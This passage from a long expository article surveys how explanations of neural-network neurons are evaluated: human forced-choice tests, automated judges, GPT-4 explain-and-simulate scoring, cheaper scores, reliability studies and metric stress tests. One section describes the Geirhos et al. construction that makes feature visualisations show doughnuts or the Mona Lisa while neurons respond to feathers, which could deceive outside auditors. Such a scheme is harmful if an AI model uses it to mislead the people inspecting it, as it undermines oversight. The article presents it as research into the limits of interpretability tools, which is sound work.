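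Colin and colleagues tried to block the shortcut by choosing weak references from the same categories as the strong ones, so that fish would appear in both sets. Accuracy for ResNet-50 neurons was 78.8% in the experiment without this control and 76.2% in the one with it. After looking through the trials, the researchers judged that the control had only partly worked, so the small drop doesn't show that the shortcut matters little.

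### Feature visualisations that mislead

A forced-choice experiment measures how useful an image is to a person, but it doesn't show whether the network processes a synthetic image in the same way as a photograph. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed that a network can process the two kinds of image completely differently. They built a neuron that responds to feathers in photographs but whose feature visualisation shows a doughnut.

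They started with an existing feather neuron, F, and a doughnut neuron, D. They then trained a small classifier, E, to output 1 for photographs and 0 for synthetic images, including the noise from which a visualisation starts. With a large constant k, the wiring amounts to

A = max(0, D − kE) + max(0, F − k(1 − E))

For a photograph, E is 1, so the large k pushes the doughnut term to zero and A equals F. During feature visualisation, E is 0, so the feather term disappears and A equals D. The program therefore optimises the image towards a doughnut. The researchers repeated this for every neuron in GoogLeNet's last layer and were able to shuffle all the visualisations, while the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a small change, they could also make a neuron's visualisation show the *Mona Lisa*.

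Another method needed no classifier. Synthetic images usually excite neurons far more than photographs do, so Geirhos and colleagues added units that stay inactive until an activation exceeds the range photographs produce. All 512 neurons in one layer of ResNet-50 then had nearly identical visualisations, and the network's accuracy didn't change. Someone who controls a network could in principle use such methods to deceive an outside auditor, though the researchers treat them mainly as a proof of concept.

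Ordinary networks contain no such circuits, so Geirhos and colleagues also devised a test for an unmodified GoogLeNet. They used the last layer, where each neuron is known to stand for one ImageNet category. For the cat neuron, for example, they compared the activations that a synthetic cat image and real cat photographs produced in every earlier layer. They scaled the similarity so that 1 was the usual value for two photographs of the same category and 0 was the value for photographs of different categories.

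The score was close to 0 through roughly the first two-thirds of the network, where a synthetic cat resembled real cats about as little as a photograph of a pizza does. The similarity rose only in the last third. This suggests that the synthetic image excites the cat neuron by a different route than photographs do. The experiment covers one network and one visualisation method, and a method that passed could still mislead in other ways, but researchers can use the test to check a new method before they trust it.

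Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on what people can infer from the images that produce the lowest and highest values, f_min and f_max, of a neuron's activation f(x). Someone who ignores these images and always guesses the midpoint between the two values will be wrong by at most (f_max − f_min)/2. No way of using the images can guarantee a smaller error for neural networks in general, because for any f, another function has the same extremes at the same images but behaves differently elsewhere. To guarantee a smaller error, a researcher needs to know much more about the function in advance, for instance that it is a straight line with a single input.

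The theorem's standard is demanding, since it requires accurate predictions for every possible input, including ones that look like static. People can still do well on photographs, as they did in the forced-choice experiments. But the argument helps explain why their accuracy fell when the queries became less extreme, and it also applies to natural top-activating images. Geirhos and colleagues advise using feature visualisation to suggest hypotheses, not to confirm them, and always looking at dataset examples alongside it. They add that other researchers have found ways to manipulate dataset examples too.

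### Replacing the human judge

Human experiments are too expensive to cover a whole network. Testing each of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 neurons would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000, according to the 2023 scaling study. Researchers have therefore used existing responses to build automated judges.

In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023), Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues replaced the participant with LPIPS, a program that uses an image network to estimate how alike two pictures look. It compares each query with the neuron's nine top images and picks the query with the closest match. They checked whether LPIPS made the same choices as the people in the scaling study. For early layers of ResNet-50, agreement reached an AUC of 0.71, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was lower for later layers, which tend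 to respond to objects and their parts.

They then scored neurons by the average similarity of their five top images. By this measure, directions found by grouping similar activations were easier to interpret than individual neurons. But nobody in the scaling study had judged directions of this kind. The participants had judged neurons in a network trained on ImageNet, whereas the new directions came from one trained on CIFAR-10, a different set of images. A high score also shows only that the top images look alike, and BERT's random directions showed that coherent examples don't prove that a network uses a direction.

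In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, introduced a closer substitute, the Machine Interpretability Score. It uses DreamSim, a similarity program adjusted to match people's judgements of which images look alike. Let E⁺ and E⁻ be the strong and weak reference images, q⁺ and q⁻ the strong and weak queries, and s(q, E) the average similarity between a query and a set of references. The estimated probability of a correct choice is

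p = σ(α[(s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)) − (s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻))])

The function σ turns any number into a probability, with zero becoming 50%. The probability p is high when the strong query looks much more like the strong references than the weak query does. The researchers had to fit only one value, α, and they did so using 5% of the neurons with human scores. A neuron's final score is the average of p over 20 trials.

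The score had a correlation of 0.80 with human accuracy on individual neurons. With only about 30 answers per neuron, even a perfect measure would have reached about 0.82. The researchers also tested the score more severely by making predictions before collecting new human data. They picked the 42 neurons with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest in each of two networks, and 236 people then took the forced-choice task. People did best on the highest-scoring neurons and worst on the lowest-scoring ones, with randomly chosen neurons in between.

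Zimmermann and colleagues then scored more than 70 million neurons in 835 networks. They estimate that doing this with human participants would have cost over a billion dollars. GoogLeNet scored highest, and networks that classified images more accurately tended to score lower. During the training of a ResNet-50, the average score jumped after the first pass through the data and then declined as accuracy improved.

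This agreement with people applies only to the task they did. The main analysis uses extreme natural images, so it has the same easy choices and category shortcut as the human experiments. A program that matches the participants well will also match them when they pick the right image for the wrong reason. The score was above chance even for an untrained ResNet-50, apparently because many of its neurons responded to colour, so a neuron can be readable without having learned anything.

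### Disputes over the measure in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have recently questioned whether neurons are the right units to compare. In a March 2026 revision of their paper, Colin and colleagues applied the forced-choice task to directions learned from a layer's activations. These directions play a role similar to an SAE's latents. With the category control, participants' accuracy on ResNet-50 was 76.2% for neurons and 85.1% for the learned directions. On VGG16, an older network, it was 77.1% for neurons and 81.5% for the learned directions.

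The change also affected which network seemed easier to read. The two networks' neurons did not differ significantly, but ResNet-50's learned directions were significantly easier to read than VGG16's. Zimmermann and colleagues had applied the Machine Interpretability Score to neurons, and it had favoured VGG16. A result from two networks can't overturn a comparison of 835, but it shows that ranking networks by their neurons may not rank them by how understandable they are. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) makes the same criticism and adds that answering by elimination gives each network a different effective chance level. If so, people may be equally accurate on two networks without understanding them equally well.

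An average over neurons can also hide opposite trends. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) used a model that processes images and text to judge whether a neuron's top images share a single theme. As networks grew, "Rosetta neurons", which have close counterparts in other networks, became more likely to have a single theme, while other neurons became less likely to. This is compatible with the 2023 experiment, which found no overall benefit from scale.

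Other researchers still rely on people's impressions, either as the measure itself or to check an automated one. For *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), 16 students looked at examples and answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether each feature was interpretable. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) compared an automated score with crowd workers' answers to 1,000 questions and found that it matched human perception of similarity well. This supports using the score to measure whether images look alike, but it doesn't show that people can predict how a neuron will respond. *VITAL* (2025) reports that its feature visualisation method beat earlier ones in a user study.

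Choosing which human answers to keep can also affect the standard. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025), participants judged how many themes a set of images contained. Some sets came from one neuron and others mixed images from two, so the researchers could check part of each person's work. They discarded results below 72% accuracy, keeping 85 of 108 results. This removes careless answers, but it could also remove answers from people who looked carefully and grouped the images differently.

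The results of automated judges depend on similar choices. When *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* varied the number of top images from 2 to 50, its judge found a single theme less often as the number increased. The gap between Rosetta neurons and other neurons stayed stable, but the proportion of neurons counted as having one meaning depends on the number of images used.

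## Language models that write and score explanations of neurons

The automated judges of image neurons only compare pictures. A language model can also describe a neuron's behaviour, so it can do the interpreter's whole job. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, May 2023) was the first large attempt at this. Researchers at OpenAI used GPT-4, then the company's newest model, to explain every neuron in GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model from 2019. GPT-4 also scored the explanations, so nobody had to read the examples or judge the results.

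### Explain, simulate, score

The researchers ran a large collection of text through GPT-2 XL and recorded each neuron's activation on every token. For each neuron, they gave GPT-4 the excerpts with the highest activations and marked each token with a number from 0 to 10 to show how active the neuron was. GPT-4, called the explainer in this role, replied with a short phrase, such as "words and phrases related to performing actions correctly or properly".

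A second copy of GPT-4, the simulator, received only this phrase and some new text, and predicted the neuron's activation on each token, again from 0 to 10. The prediction was the average of the possible numbers, weighted by the probability the simulator assigned to each. For example, if it assigned 50% to 8 and 50% to 10, the prediction was 9.

The explanation's score is the correlation between the predictions, s, and the real activations, a:

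r = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(aᵢ − ā) / √( Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² × Σ(aᵢ − ā)² )

Here i runs over the tokens, and s̄ and ā are the averages of the two lists. A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the activations, and 0 means that they are unrelated. Suppose the text has five tokens, with these invented numbers:

| | they | executed | it | properly | today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation (a) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
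| Predicted activation (s) | 0 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

Both rows average 2. Subtracting 2 gives −2, 0, −2, 6, −2 for the real activations and −2, 2, −2, 4, −2 for the predictions. The products of the pairs add up to 36 and the squares add up to 48 and 32, so r = 36/√(48 × 32), or about 0.92. If the simulator had swapped its two non-zero predictions, giving "executed" a higher value than "properly", the score would still have been 0.61, largely because it correctly predicted zero for the other three tokens.

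Most neurons are inactive on most text, so a few random excerpts may contain no activity to predict. In their course notes *Automated Interpretability*, Atkinson and Feucht (2024) explain that the researchers therefore also used "top-and-random" scores, which mix a neuron's top-activating excerpts with random ones.

To test whether an explanation also captures what the neuron contributes to the output, Bills and colleagues had another measure, ablation scoring, which replaces the real activations with the predicted ones while GPT-2 XL is running:

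ablation score = 1 − D(predicted) / D(average)

D(predicted) is how much this replacement changes the model's next-token probabilities. D(average) is the change when the neuron always outputs its average activation instead. Perfect predictions get a score of 1, and predictions no better than the average get 0. Ablation scoring took a lot of compute, so the researchers mostly used correlation, which they found to be a reasonable proxy. They also checked that people preferred the higher-scoring explanations, because an explainer and a simulator could score well using phrases that mean nothing to a human reader.

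### Low scores for GPT-4 and for people

GPT-2 XL has 307,200 of these neurons, and most of their explanations scored poorly. The average score was about 0.15, and in most layers the most common scores were close to zero. OpenAI counted just over 1,000 explanations that scored at least 0.8, while a later study counted about 1,700. In its announcement, OpenAI described most of these well-explained neurons as not very interesting.

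Human contractors also wrote explanations, which GPT-4 scored in the same way. These explanations averaged 0.18, according to *用 AI 來解釋 AI* ("Using AI to explain AI"), a set of university lecture slides. That was only 0.03 higher than the average for GPT-4's explanations, so GPT-4's skill as an explainer can't have been the main reason for the low scores. Many neurons may have no short description, and a weak simulator will give a low score even to a correct description.

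The slides include two neurons that GPT-4 explained incorrectly. It described one as responding to "words related to general concepts, titles, and partial terms", but the human explanation was that the neuron responds to words just after a misspelling. It described the other as responding to "numbers, ordinal terms, and possessive constructions", but the human explanation was that the neuron responds when a pattern in the text breaks. The words that activated each neuron had little in common because the neuron was responding to what came before them. GPT-4 generalized from the words themselves, and its descriptions were loose enough to cover them all.

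Asking GPT-4 for possible counterexamples and letting it revise its explanation raised the scores. For one neuron, GPT-4 first wrote "all", then narrowed this to "not all" after seeing sentences that contained "all" but did not activate the neuron. Scores also rose, though slowly, with the size of the explainer model. They were lower for deeper layers and dropped sharply when the researchers studied larger models instead of GPT-2 XL.

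In another experiment, Bills and colleagues started with a random direction in layer 10, had GPT-4 explain it, and adjusted the direction so that its activations matched the simulator's predictions more closely. After several rounds, the directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. This shows that some directions are much easier to describe than single neurons. But the procedure selects directions for being easy to describe and does not check whether GPT-2 XL uses them.

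### Errors behind the highest scores

OpenAI took a score of 0.8 to mean that an explanation accounts for most of a neuron's top-activating behaviour. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) randomly sampled 300 explanations that scored at least 0.8. They treated each as a prediction that the neuron activates on everything the explanation describes and on nothing else.

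A prediction like this produces a false positive when a word fits the explanation but the neuron stays inactive. To find false positives, the researchers had GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, list 20 words or phrases that fit each explanation and use each in a sentence. A false negative is a word that activates the neuron but doesn't fit the explanation. To find these, they searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether it fit the explanation. They checked the sentences by hand, found over 95% valid, and removed those that were wrong or ambiguous.

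On average, the neurons activated on 64% of the words that fit their explanations (the precision), and the explanations covered 50% of the words that activated the neurons (the recall). The F1 score, which combines the two, was 0.56. It was 0.00 when the researchers paired the explanations with random neurons, so the explanations contained information about their neurons. But one neuron labelled "days of the week" activated on "Wednesday" and not on "Thursday", and it also activated in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

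The 300 GPT-4 scores had a correlation of −0.1 with F1, so choosing the highest wouldn't have helped, though all of them lay between 0.8 and 1, which leaves little room for a strong correlation. The test counts any activation above zero, which is strict because OpenAI had only claimed to explain the top activations. This makes recall look worse but precision look better, because even a faint response to "Thursday" would have counted as a success.

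Huang and colleagues use a small example to show how a wrong explanation can get a perfect score from GPT-4. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000", and its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". GPT-4 scores it on ten excerpts, five with top activations and five chosen at random. The top five all contain "2000", so the mistake can only show up if a random excerpt happens to contain "2001". If a fraction q of all excerpts do, the chance of this is

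1 − (1 − q)⁵ ≈ 5q

If q is 0.1%, the mistake would go undetected about 199 times out of 200. Writing a sentence that contains "2001" would reveal it immediately.

The researchers also used activation patching to test whether the neurons had the causal role that their explanations suggested. If certain neurons encode the year, replacing their activations on "The year after 2023 is" with those from "The year after 2000 is" should make the model answer 2001. The researchers devised similar tasks about numbers, verb tenses and capital cities, covering concepts that appear in about 80,000 of the explanations. They patched many neurons at a time, choosing them in three ways: by how highly GPT-4 had scored an explanation that named the concept, by how closely the neurons' activations followed the concept's words, and at random.

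On most tasks, the neurons chosen by their explanations affected the answers about as much as the random ones. Among them, only the neurons for numbers had a larger effect. The neurons chosen by their activations had much larger effects, and in the first layer the top 20% of them accounted for 80% of the layer's effect. So the model contained neurons that mattered for these tasks, but somebody who relied on the explanations would have missed most of them.

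OpenAI had acknowledged this limitation in its announcement, which said that the explanations cover only the text that activates a neuron, and that a neuron active on full stops might be preparing a capital letter or counting sentences. The causal test therefore sets a higher standard than OpenAI had claimed the explanations meet, but explanations used to edit a model need to pass it.

Even a correct explanation can be hard to test if its wording is vague. More than 30% of the GPT-4 explanations contain the phrase "related to". Huang and colleagues ask whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" includes all Italian food or only the ingredients of a pizza, and whether "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" includes question marks. Two people who interpret the same explanation differently could get different error rates when they test it. Huang and colleagues suggest that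 a programming language might work better than English, and *Semantic Regexes* (2025) moves in that direction by having models write explanations in a structured language.

### Cheaper scores

Simulation is also slow, because the simulator has to predict a number for every token. This became a bigger problem when researchers moved from neurons to SAEs, which can have millions of latents. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) replaced the numbers with yes-or-no questions. In detection scoring, a model reads the explanation and a passage, and judges whether the latent is active anywhere in the passage. In fuzzing, some tokens in the passage are marked, and the model judges whether they are the ones that activate the latent.

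They argue that predicting whether an SAE latent will be active at all is more important than predicting how strongly, because a latent is active in fewer than 0.01% of passages.

The two scores are sensitive to different mistakes. Suppose a latent activates on "right" only when it means "correct", and the explanation is "the word *right*". Fuzzing will give this explanation a high score, because marks around "right" fit it and marks around other words don't. Detection will give it a lower score, because the scoring model will also label passages about turning right as activating. Paulo and colleagues recommend using both.

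With Llama 3.1 70B as the scoring model, detection costs about $590 per 100,000 latents and fuzzing about $680. The fastest form of simulation costs about $3,600, and the token-by-token version, which works with ordinary commercial models, costs $18,700. EleutherAI, the research group behind the work, estimated a total cost of $1,300 with Llama for the 1.5 million latents in a set of GPT-2 SAEs, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

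Fuzzing and detection, which take less compute than simulation, agreed with human ratings about as well as simulation did. Raters judged how well 81 explanations fit a total of 700 passages, on a scale from "not related" to a full description of the activations. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. This is useful evidence, but the raters judged only whether an explanation seemed to fit, not what it let them predict.

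Paulo and colleagues also varied the examples they showed to the explainer, which normally received 40 passages of 32 tokens. When all the examples came from the top activations, the explanations were short, specific and good at ruling out inactive passages, but failed more often on passages that activated the latent weakly. Examples from the whole range of activations produced explanations that covered more cases but were sometimes too broad to be useful. The researchers could see this difference, which a test on top activations alone would have hidden, because they scored each explanation on 100 inactive passages and 100 active ones, ten from each tenth of the activation range.

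Some latents score badly because the explainer looks at the text that activates them, when their effect on the model's output is easier to describe. One latent in Gemma 2 9B makes the model produce words about reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple description. For latents like this, the researchers devised intervention scoring, which increases the latent's activation while the model writes and measures how much easier the explanation is to guess from the resulting text. Latents with low fuzzing scores tended to do slightly better on this measure, so a low score from detection or fuzzing doesn't prove that a latent has no explanation.

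### An explainer trained on its best answers

In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) returned to explaining neurons and scoring the explanations by simulation, but they trained both the model that writes the explanations and the model that simulates the activations. Their research lab, Transluce, explained all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with separate explanations for each neuron's most positive and most negative activations.

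They first had a small model, GPT-4o-mini, write 50 explanations for each of 2,000 neurons. They scored these with a simulator they had trained to predict activations, then trained GPT-4o-mini further on the highest-scoring ones. The improved explainer then wrote 25 explanations for every neuron in the model they were explaining, and they again used the simulator to pick the best. The total cost was about $21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron.

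Writing many explanations helped because they varied so much. Five attempts to explain one neuron included "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation", which scored 0.01, and a suggestion about stability and reliability, which scored 0.08. The best explanation, that the neuron responds to word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", scored 0.86. Someone who read only one of the other explanations could easily have found it plausible.

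To compare the results with human work, four experts wrote explanations for a few neurons. The highest scorer, a member of the research team, then explained 100 random neurons. This person saw the same examples as the explainer and could use the simulator to improve each attempt. The automated explanations scored 0.61 on average and the human ones 0.55, and the automated explanation scored higher for 75 of the 100 neurons.

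The comparison favours the automated explainer in two ways. It had 25 attempts per neuron, while the expert averaged about three, and the simulator was trained on explanations written by a similar explainer. When the researchers used a simulator without this training, the average scores fell to 0.38 for the automated explanations and 0.34 for the expert's. The automated explanations' lead shrank, but they still scored higher for 65 neurons. Both averages are much higher than the 0.15 from 2023, but the studies used different models and text, so the difference doesn't measure progress in explaining neurons.

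The test text for each neuron consisted of 20 top-activating excerpts and only five random ones, which leaves much the same gap that Huang and colleagues found. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the explanations may not describe lower activations, and report that neurons labelled "bible" were sometimes active on text unrelated to the Bible. They also warn that a trained simulator could learn to reward wording that is less clear to people.

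### Scores that depend on the draw

By late 2025, researchers had many ways to score explanations, but simulation was still the most popular. In *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, a survey of the field, Feldhus and Kopf (2025) list far more studies under simulation than under any other measure. They object that a high score might reflect the simulator's skill at spotting patterns instead of the quality of the explanation. They also find that human evaluation is less common than in neighbouring fields, and call for more tests of how changing a neuron or latent affects a model's output.

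Scores can also change for reasons that have nothing to do with the explanation's subject. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored about 250 SAE latents repeatedly, changing one part of the procedure at a time. They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, or ICC:

ICC = variance between latents / (variance between latents + variance within each latent)

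An ICC near 1 means that each latent keeps roughly the same score when the procedure changes. Near 0, a latent's own scores vary so much that they hide any difference between latents. (An estimate can fall slightly below 0 by chance.) These are the results for Pythia-160M, a small language model:

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw of examples | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
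| Text collection | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Explainer model | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Wording of the explanation | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 |

Simulation and detection scores depended heavily on which examples were drawn, but barely on how the explanation was worded. The ten latents with the best simulation or detection scores on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another draw about as much as two random sets would have. Results for a larger model, Apertus-8B, were similar. A different text collection can change a latent's score for a good reason, as with the BERT neurons, but a new draw from the same collection shouldn't.

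Averages over many latents were much steadier, with average detection scores ranging only from 0.655 to 0.688 across four text collections. A researcher can therefore report a stable average without knowing which latents have good explanations. Even averages are risky for comparing types of SAE, since the type accounted for less than 7% of the variation in simulation scores on Pythia-160M, while the random draw accounted for 59%.

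Fuzzing did worst when the wording changed, although in the study by Paulo and colleagues it had agreed best with people. A low ICC doesn't prove that fuzzing measures nothing, because it can also arise when the latents are all about equally easy to explain. The study tests only whether scores are repeatable, not whether they are correct.

### What automation removes and what it keeps

Automation removes human fatigue. The expert in the Transluce study spent about 3.6 minutes on each neuron, so writing even one explanation per neuron for the whole model would have taken more than 27,000 hours. Automation also makes larger samples practical. Neuroscope shows a reader twenty examples, while Paulo and colleagues tested explanations on 200 passages. And because a program selects the passages by a fixed rule, nobody can leave out those that don't fit the explanation.

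People still write that rule, however. Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring neurons and latents, offers several explainers with different settings. Its *np_max-act-logits* gives the explainer 24 tokens around the highest activation and the ten output tokens that the latent promotes most. If a latent responds to something fifty tokens earlier, the explainer won't receive that text. The site has also offered a modified version of OpenAI's 2023 method, called *oai_token-act-pair*.

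The instructions given to the explainer also affect the explanation. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* compares explanations of the same neuron under five prompts designed by people. One prompt led to "phrases that indicate an evaluation or judgement", another to "verbs followed by adverbs or prepositions", and a third to "conversational phrases or idioms commonly used in spoken English". These explanations describe meaning, grammar and style, and their ratings ranged from 2.6 to 4.8.

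Explainers learn to write from human text, so they may miss unfamiliar concepts just as people do. Feldhus and Kopf ask whether explainers also tend to miss familiar concepts that involve relations between words, such as subject-verb agreement, while finding simple categories, such as city names. GPT-4's failure to spot the misspelling and the broken pattern is consistent with this tendency, but two neurons from 2023 are too few to establish it.

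Like people, explainer models also tend to favor tidy explanations, partly because people ask for them. Paulo and colleagues prompted their explainer to write a concise description and told it that it needn't mention uninformative examples. The explainer can therefore leave out a passage that doesn't fit, even if the sampling rule included it, just as a person might. A concise description is easier to read and test, but an explainer that has to write one will do so even for a neuron that responds to several unrelated things.

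Finally, people design the score, and automation makes its design more influential. Choi and colleagues used their score to pick the best of 25 explanations and to train the explainer. If a score gives little weight to false positives, training an explainer on it does little to discourage them, and the same weakness can then affect hundreds of thousands of explanations.

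## Testing whether a score notices a wrong explanation

An explanation can be wrong because it leaves out things that activate the neuron or includes things that don't, and many scores detect only one of these mistakes. Suppose a researcher runs 10,000 images through a network and a neuron fires (its activation passes a chosen threshold) on 500 of them. The label "dog" fits 100 of the images, and the neuron fires on all 100. The label "animal" fits 1,000 images, and the neuron fires on 450 of those. The 20 images with the highest activations all show dogs.

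Someone who checks only those 20 images will give "dog" a score of 100%. "Animal" would also get 100%, because every dog is an animal. Precision and recall do separate the two labels. As in the study by Huang and colleagues, precision is the share of a label's images that make the neuron fire, and recall is the share of the images making it fire that fit the label. (Some papers swap the two names.) The F1 score combines them:

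F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Label | Top 20 images that fit | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 100% | 100/100 = 1 | 100/500 = 0.2 | 0.33 |
| animal | 100% | 450/1,000 = 0.45 | 450/500 = 0.9 | 0.6 |

"Animal" is the better label by F1, but it isn't a good one, because the neuron doesn't fire on 550 of the animal images. Nobody could discover this from the top 20 images, since the neuron fires on all of them. Those images also didn't show that the neuron fires on 400 images without a dog.

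Precision and recall can each mislead when used alone. The label "dog" scores higher on precision, while "animal" scores higher on recall. The label "image" would have perfect recall because it fits all 10,000 images, but its F1 score is only about 0.10.

### A common form for 19 methods

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, showed that 19 earlier evaluation methods, which look very different, all do roughly the same thing. Each method compares two lists that have one entry for every input in the probing dataset. The list a_k contains the activations of neuron k. The list c_t records whether concept t is present, with 1 for yes, 0 for no, and a fraction if the raters disagree or a model is unsure. The explanation's score is then

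score = s_M(a_k, c_t)

where M is the metric, the formula that compares the lists. The methods differ in their metric, in who or what supplies c_t, in whether an entry stands for a whole image, a pixel or a token, and in which inputs they use. In OpenAI's simulation method, for instance, c_t contains GPT-4's predictions and M is correlation. The forced-choice experiments also fit approximately, with reference images taking the place of a written label.

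When crowd workers judge whether a label fits a neuron's top images, they are measuring recall with a very high threshold for firing. In the example, only 20 images would count as firing, instead of 500. This saves work because nobody has to label the other 9,980 images. Oikarinen and colleagues knew of no earlier human study that had used a metric without this kind of weakness.

### Network Dissection and CLIP-Dissect

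Two of the programs that name image neurons show how much depends on the source of c_t. *Network Dissection* (2017) introduced one of them, which takes c_t from people. The paper also introduced Broden, the collection of images theprogram uses, in which people had marked the pixels belonging to each colour, texture, object or scene.

The program records where in each image a neuron is active and enlarges this coarse map to the size of the image. It keeps only the top 0.5% of the neuron's activations across the dataset, according to *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022). It then scores each concept by intersection over union (IoU), the same ratio of shared to total area that was used to assign neuron 239 its two names.

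The neuron gets the name of the concept with the highest IoU. If the two areas are equally large, an overlap of about 8% of each is enough to pass the usual threshold of 0.04. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises this threshold as surprisingly low and unexplained, and adds that a match doesn't show whether the network uses the neuron for that concept. The method also can't find a concept that nobody marked. *Network Dissection* acknowledges that a neuron for a familiar concept will score badly if the concept is missing from Broden.

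CLIP-Dissect, which Oikarinen and Weng introduced in 2023, doesn't need marked images. A researcher supplies a list of words and a set of images, and CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, estimates how well each word fits each image. The program then chooses the word whose estimates best match the neuron's activations. Its metric is a version of

WPMI = Σ [log cᵢ − λ log c̄]

where i runs over the images that strongly activate the neuron and c̄ is the concept's average over all images. The first term rewards a concept that fits the neuron's images. The second penalises one that fits nearly everything, and λ, which a person chooses, sets the size of the penalty. CLIP-Dissect named the 2,048 neurons in one layer of ResNet-50 in about five minutes, whereas Network Dissection took about an hour. It can use any vocabulary, but its labels are a model's guesses instead of people's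 markings.

### Deleting and adding labels

To test the metrics, Oikarinen and colleagues damaged labels that described a neuron well and checked whether the score fell. In the missing labels test, they deleted each label with a probability of one half, which imitates an explanation that is too specific, such as "black cat" for a neuron that responds to all cats. In the extra labels test, they added labels to random inputs until the number of labels doubled, which imitates an explanation that is too general.

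They rescaled every metric to run from 0 to 1 and counted a fall only if it was larger than 0.001. To pass, a metric had to fall for more than 90% of neurons in both tests. It had to do this for real neurons, from image and language models, and for simulated neurons whose activations matched a concept perfectly. The table gives the results for real neurons.

| Metric | Fell after labels were deleted | Fell after labels were added | Passed overall |
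|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | no |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | no |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | no |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | no |
| Inverse AUC | 52.8% | 100.0% | no |
| Mean activation difference | 59.8% | 99.3% | no |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 87.8% | 60.3% | no |
| Correlation, all inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% | yes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | yes |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | yes |
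| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | yes |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | yes |

AUC measures whether inputs that activate the neuron fit the label better than other inputs do, and inverse AUC measures whether inputs that fit the label activate the neuron more than other inputs do. The mean activation difference compares the neuron's average activation on inputs with and without the label. AUPRC summarises precision and recall over every possible threshold for the label.

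Adding labels can't lower recall, because the active inputs that already had the label keep it. Deleting labels at random doesn't lower precision on average, because the neuron fires on about the same proportion of the inputs that still have the label. F1 and IoU pass both tests because they penalise both mistakes. They always rank explanations in the same order, since F1 = 2 × IoU/(1 + IoU).

WPMI, CLIP-Dissect's metric, passed with some settings but not others, and it failed the extra labels test when λ was small. Whether it can detect an explanation that is too general therefore depends partly on the value of λ that a person chooses.

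### Why rare concepts cause trouble

Most of the failing metrics work well when a neuron fires on at least 10% of inputs. They fail on rarer concepts because, as in the simulation by Yan and colleagues, the many inputs that neither activate the neuron nor fit the label hide the mistakes. Let γ be the proportion of inputs on which a perfectly labelled neuron fires. After the extra labels test, precision is 0.5 and recall is still 1, so

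accuracy = 1 − γ, but F1 = 2/3

For a neuron that fires on one input in 10,000, accuracy is still 99.99% even though half of the labels are wrong. In the opening example, "dog" even has a higher accuracy (96%) than "animal" (94%), and a label that fits none of the images, such as "unicorn", would score 95%.

AUC has a similar problem in both directions, yet *Circuit Insights* (2025) lists it, as AUROC, among the usual ways to quantify explanation scores. AUC can also fail to distinguish neurons from one another. In *Beyond Anecdotal Evidence*, Bocini (2025) measured how selective ten neurons were with a score equivalent to inverse AUC under standard statistical assumptions. All ten scored almost exactly 1. High scores were expected because Bocini had chosen highly selective neurons, but the measure could hardly separate them.

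Correlation passes when researchers calculate it over all inputs but fails with top-and-random sampling, the usual shortcut for scoring explanations of language model neurons. Oikarinen and colleagues sampled 25 inputs from a neuron's top 0.2% and 25 at random. When simulated neurons fired on one input in 1,000, the score fell in only 2.7% of trials of the extra labels test. This is because a small random sample rarely includes an input that would reveal the mistake, the same reason Huang and colleagues gave with their example of "the years 2000 and 2001".

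The problem is worse for SAE latents, many of which are active on far fewer than one in 1,000 inputs. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) looks at a related concern, structural shortcuts in the data used for automated scores.

Inputs written or drawn to fit an explanation have the opposite weakness. *CoSy* (2024) generates images from a label and compares the neuron's activations on them and on ordinary images. Some of the ordinary images will contain the concept, but the method counts them all as lacking it, so c_t has missing labels. Researchers therefore tend to choose metrics that ignore missing labels, such as inverse AUC, but these metrics can't detect explanations that are too specific. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest measuring precision on generated inputs and recall on natural ones, as Huang and colleagues did.

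### How far the tests can be trusted

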